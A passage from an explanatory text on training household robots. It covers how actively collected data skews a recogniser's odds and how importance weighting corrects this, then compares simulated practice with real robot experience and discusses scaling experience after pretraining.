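The training data inflate the odds by a factor of 999/9 = 111. This matters because a network that estimates probabilities in effect combines these prior odds with the evidence in the image:

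odds given the image = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common an image is when there is a broken mug than when there isn't. For a blurred white shape with a ratio of 50, the correct odds of a broken mug are 50/999, a probability of about 5%. Using the training data's odds, the network would give 50/9, a probability of about 85%, and the robot would keep stopping for crumpled napkins it mistook for broken mugs.

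If the collected pictures are typical of each class, engineers can correct this after training by dividing the network's odds by 111. But active learning often favours confusing pictures within each class too, and then a single correction is not enough.

A more general remedy is to weight each example during training. Let p(s) be the share of situation s in the home and q(s) its share of the collected data. The *importance weight* is

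w(s) = p(s) / q(s)

and the corrected average over n examples is

average error = (1/n) × Σ w(sᵢ) × error(sᵢ)

Situation s appears in the collected data in proportion to q(s), and each picture of it is weighted by p(s)/q(s). The q(s) cancels, so on average each situation contributes in proportion to p(s), its frequency in the home. Here broken mugs make up 0.1% of scenes in the home but 10% of the collected pictures, so each picture of one has a weight of 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. Every other picture has a weight of 0.999/0.9 = 1.11. Among 1,000 pictures, the 100 of broken mugs together count as one picture and the other 900 count as 999.

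This corrects the distortion but removes the emphasis on broken mugs that active collection added. The extra pictures are still useful, because the network can learn from 100 different broken mugs instead of one. But someone who considers a missed broken mug much worse than a false alarm should penalize misses more heavily rather than rely on an accidental excess of hazards in the data.

### When the weights are large

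Weighted averages become unreliable when a few examples carry most of the weight. A standard measure of this is

effective n = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

In the example above, 1,000 pictures are equivalent to about 902 equally weighted ones, so the loss is small. The loss is much larger if the robot favors odd angles so strongly that ordinary side views, 90% of what it sees in the home, make up only 1% of its data. Each of the ten side views among 1,000 pictures then has a weight of 90, and the effective number falls to about 12. One wrong label on a side view counts as much as 90 wrong labels on pictures with a weight of 1.

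Keeping some ordinary data prevents this. *Physical AI* suggests dividing the collection budget into three parts: common situations, situations where the model is uncertain or often wrong, and rare risks and new tasks. If a third of the data matches how often situations occur in the home, q(s) is at least p(s)/3, so no weight can exceed 3.

Weights also can't correct for a complete omission, because if q(s) is zero, there are no examples to weight. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) points out that this happens when a rule always selects the highest-scoring images, since the rest have no chance of being chosen. The rule can instead draw images at random with probabilities that rise with their scores, or choose uniformly at random some of the time.

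Active learning needs a slightly different weight because each label removes an image from the pool and changes the chances for the rest. For the m-th of M labels from a pool of N images, Farquhar and colleagues use

weight = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

where q is the probability with which the rule chose that image. With 100 labels from a pool of 10,000, a first image that was ten times as likely as average to be chosen gets a weight of about 0.11, and one that was a tenth as likely gets about 9.9. If every remaining image is equally likely at each step, all the weights are 1.

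Farquhar and colleagues then tested whether removing the bias produces better models. It helped when they fitted a straight line to curved data. A line can't fit every point on a curve, so selecting too many unusual points pulls it away from the rest. With the weights, fitting to a few labelled points gave nearly the same line as fitting to the whole pool with labels.

For a small neural network that classified handwritten digits, the corrective weights removed the bias but made accuracy slightly worse. The researchers' explanation is that two opposite biases had partly cancelled out. A network fits its training images better than new ones, which makes its error look too low, while active learning picks difficult images, which makes the error look too high. The weights remove only the bias from active learning, so overfitting is no longer offset.

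Importance weights may also have little effect on large networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influence a deep network early in training, but the effect fades if the network can classify all its training examples correctly. At that point, it no longer has to trade one kind of error for another. Some common training techniques partly restore the effect. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained the fading theoretically. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes an alternative called importance tempering, which changes the temperature used to convert the network's scores into probabilities.

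Mirchandani and colleagues found something similar with robots. When they raised the share of autonomous data in training from 25% to 75%, success rose by about ten points on one of the two real tasks and fell by about ten on the other. They concluded that the mix hardly mattered.

These findings give a recogniser's makers little reason to weight its training data routinely. However, Farquhar and colleagues recommend weighting test results whenever the test examples were actively chosen, since a finished model can no longer overfit to them. Suppose the recogniser gets 20% of broken mugs wrong and 1% of everything else. Without weighting, a test on the actively collected mix would give an error rate of 2.9%, while the rate in the home would be 1.02%.

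### Situations a robot should not seek

Some situations are rare because people work hard to prevent them. Sergey Levine, a roboticist at Physical Intelligence, said on an Imbue podcast that a robot learning by trial and error at home would probably break the window, then the dishes, then itself. A novelty reward does nothing to discourage such damage. An agent stuck in front of a noisy TV only wastes time, but one that finds falling mugs hard to predict may push them off the worktop.

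Subtracting a penalty for expected damage helps only if the robot can predict the damage. To learn this from its own experience, the robot would have to break things first, so it needs another source of information, such as human rules, existing recordings or a simulator.

For high-risk situations, *Physical AI* recommends confined spaces, low speeds, safe proxy tasks and simulation before anyone considers causing a real accident. A new policy should pass checks on recorded data, then run in a restricted area, then move slowly without a load, and only then work normally. Around people, public roads or dangerous materials, collectors should rely on near misses and controlled disturbances.

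Low speed helps a great deal because the energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed:

energy = ½ × mass × speed²

Running the arm at a quarter of its normal speed cuts its kinetic energy to a sixteenth, and using a plastic mug in place of a china one is also a sensible way to limit damage. But both precautions change what the robot learns. A slow grip may hold where a fast one would slip, and a dropped plastic mug bounces instead of shattering. Importance weights can't correct for this, because they only change how much each recording counts.

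Safety systems also cut recordings short. If a guard stops the arm just before it hits a glass, the robot records the approach but not the collision. *Physical AI* advises recording who or what ended each attempt, because an emergency stop by a person and a broken motor mean different things for training. It also advises storing both the policy's original command and the movement that followed. Otherwise, a robot may learn from a person's intervention as if its own policy had produced the movement.

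### Can simulated practice replace the real thing?

A robot can fail a thousand times in a simulator without breaking any real objects, which makes it appealing to do nearly all the practice there. Vedder expects such practice to follow large-scale imitation, and he favours conventional physics simulators built from real scenes. He considers it untenable for people to correct a robot on every new task until it becomes reliable.

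His main evidence is the history of language models. Models trained only to imitate text produced confident guesses when they lacked an answer, and their later output relied on their own mistakes as evidence. Reinforcement learning, which scores the outcome of a whole attempt, greatly reduced both problems. It might also help a robot that carries on after missing a handle.

*Physical AI* reports several results in favour of simulation. Legged robots trained entirely in simulation now routinely walk in the real world without further training. A manipulation model pretrained on 630,000 simulated recordings matched one pretrained mostly on real robot data. Policies trained in many loose variations of a real scene succeeded in the real scene 90% of the time, compared with 25% for policies trained in one faithful replica.

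The best reply to Vedder's comparison with language models is that a program can check a sum exactly, while a simulator only approximates physical contact, such as a wet handle slipping through a gripper. Trial and error can then reward behaviour that works only because of the approximation, such as a grip that holds when the handle should slide. *Physical AI* suggests repeating successful attempts with smaller time steps and altered contact settings, and discarding those that no longer work. This catches errors in the calculation, but not errors caused by leaving a physical property out of the simulator.

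Levine's essay *Sporks of AGI* argues more broadly against relying on substitutes for real robot data, including simulation, videos of people and recordings from handheld grippers. People have to decide how each substitute corresponds to a real robot, and those decisions eventually limit what a model can learn. More capable models are also better at distinguishing substitutes from reality, so less of what they learn carries over to real robots. Hiding the differences from a model makes it less capable. Levine therefore treats substitutes as a supplement to real robot data.

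One reader replied that this leaves open how much real data a robot needs, since a tennis player can learn most strokes in drills before facing strong opponents. Another doubted that anyone proposes using only simulated data, and suggested that simulators might improve faster than models learn to recognise them. These are good objections to a strict reading of Levine, but if substitutes only supplement real data, the dispute is mostly about how much of each to use.

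Zheng and colleagues measured the contribution of each source for their five tasks:

| Training data | π0.5 success (%) | GR00T success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 32.8 | 9.2 |
| Demonstrations and simulated data | 45.2 | 41.2 |
| Demonstrations and robot data | 80.0 | 49.6 |
| All three | 82.8 | 57.6 |

For π0.5, real experience was far more useful than simulated experience, and adding simulation helped little. For GR00T, another pretrained model, simulated data did almost as well as real data. The third row also depends partly on simulation, because the agent that helped to collect the real data had practised in it. This practice reduced the need for real trials but did not remove it. When the agent learned its interventions only on real robots, the system succeeded 75% of the time after 100 trials. When the agent learned them in simulation first, the system reached 77% after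 80 real trials and 82.8% after 100.

### Experience as something to scale

Levine's answer to the shortage of real data is to put robots to work. He told Dwarkesh Patel that once robots are useful enough to deploy, they can collect experience and improve from it. But a working robot's surroundings stay the same, so most of its experience is repetitive. On the podcast *Automated*, Levine said that useful experience lies in what child psychologists call the "zone of proximal development", the tasks just beyond what a learner can manage alone.

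In *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained*, Jun Jin (2026) treats experience after pretraining as a separate thing to scale, alongside data, model size and computing power. Pretraining gives the robot a good start, but homes keep changing, and no fixed dataset can cover every change. Jin values each interaction by how much it improves later abilities rather than counting raw hours, so one failure followed by a correction and a recovery may be worth more than 10,000 easy successes.

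Jin also doubts that reinforcement learning after pretraining solves the problem. The method works well on a known task with a clear reward, but in a home somebody has to define success, exploration can cause damage, and training on one task can erase skills learned on another. Practice in a simulator avoids the damage but still requires people to notice that the home has changed and build the new scene.

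Jin's measure could be called circular, because if only experience that improves the robot counts, more of it is bound to help. Jin's proposed test partly addresses this by measuring improvement separately. A robot works through a long stream of new, changing conditions without being told when a task begins or the conditions change. At each point, the evaluator compares the robot's expected result with that of the best available alternative, such as a specialised policy or a recovery routine. If the robot would succeed 60% of the time and the alternative 80%, the robot's *regret* is 20 percentage points. Experience is worth scaling if regret on new streams keeps falling as experience grows.

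Vedder could reply that better pretraining may make most of this experience unnecessary, citing GPT-6 Astra's basic robot skills. Jin needs evidence that improvement continues where pretraining stops. Three rounds of collection by Zheng and colleagues provide some early evidence. Success with π0.5 rose from 32.8% to 56.0%, 75.2% and then 82.8%, while the share of attempts that needed the agent's help fell from 54.1% to 21.5%. But each gain was smaller than the last, simulated data contributed to all of them, and the robots repeated five known tasks with a reset after every attempt. Jin's test would remove the resets and the fixed task list, which are also the parts of autonomous collection that require so much human work.
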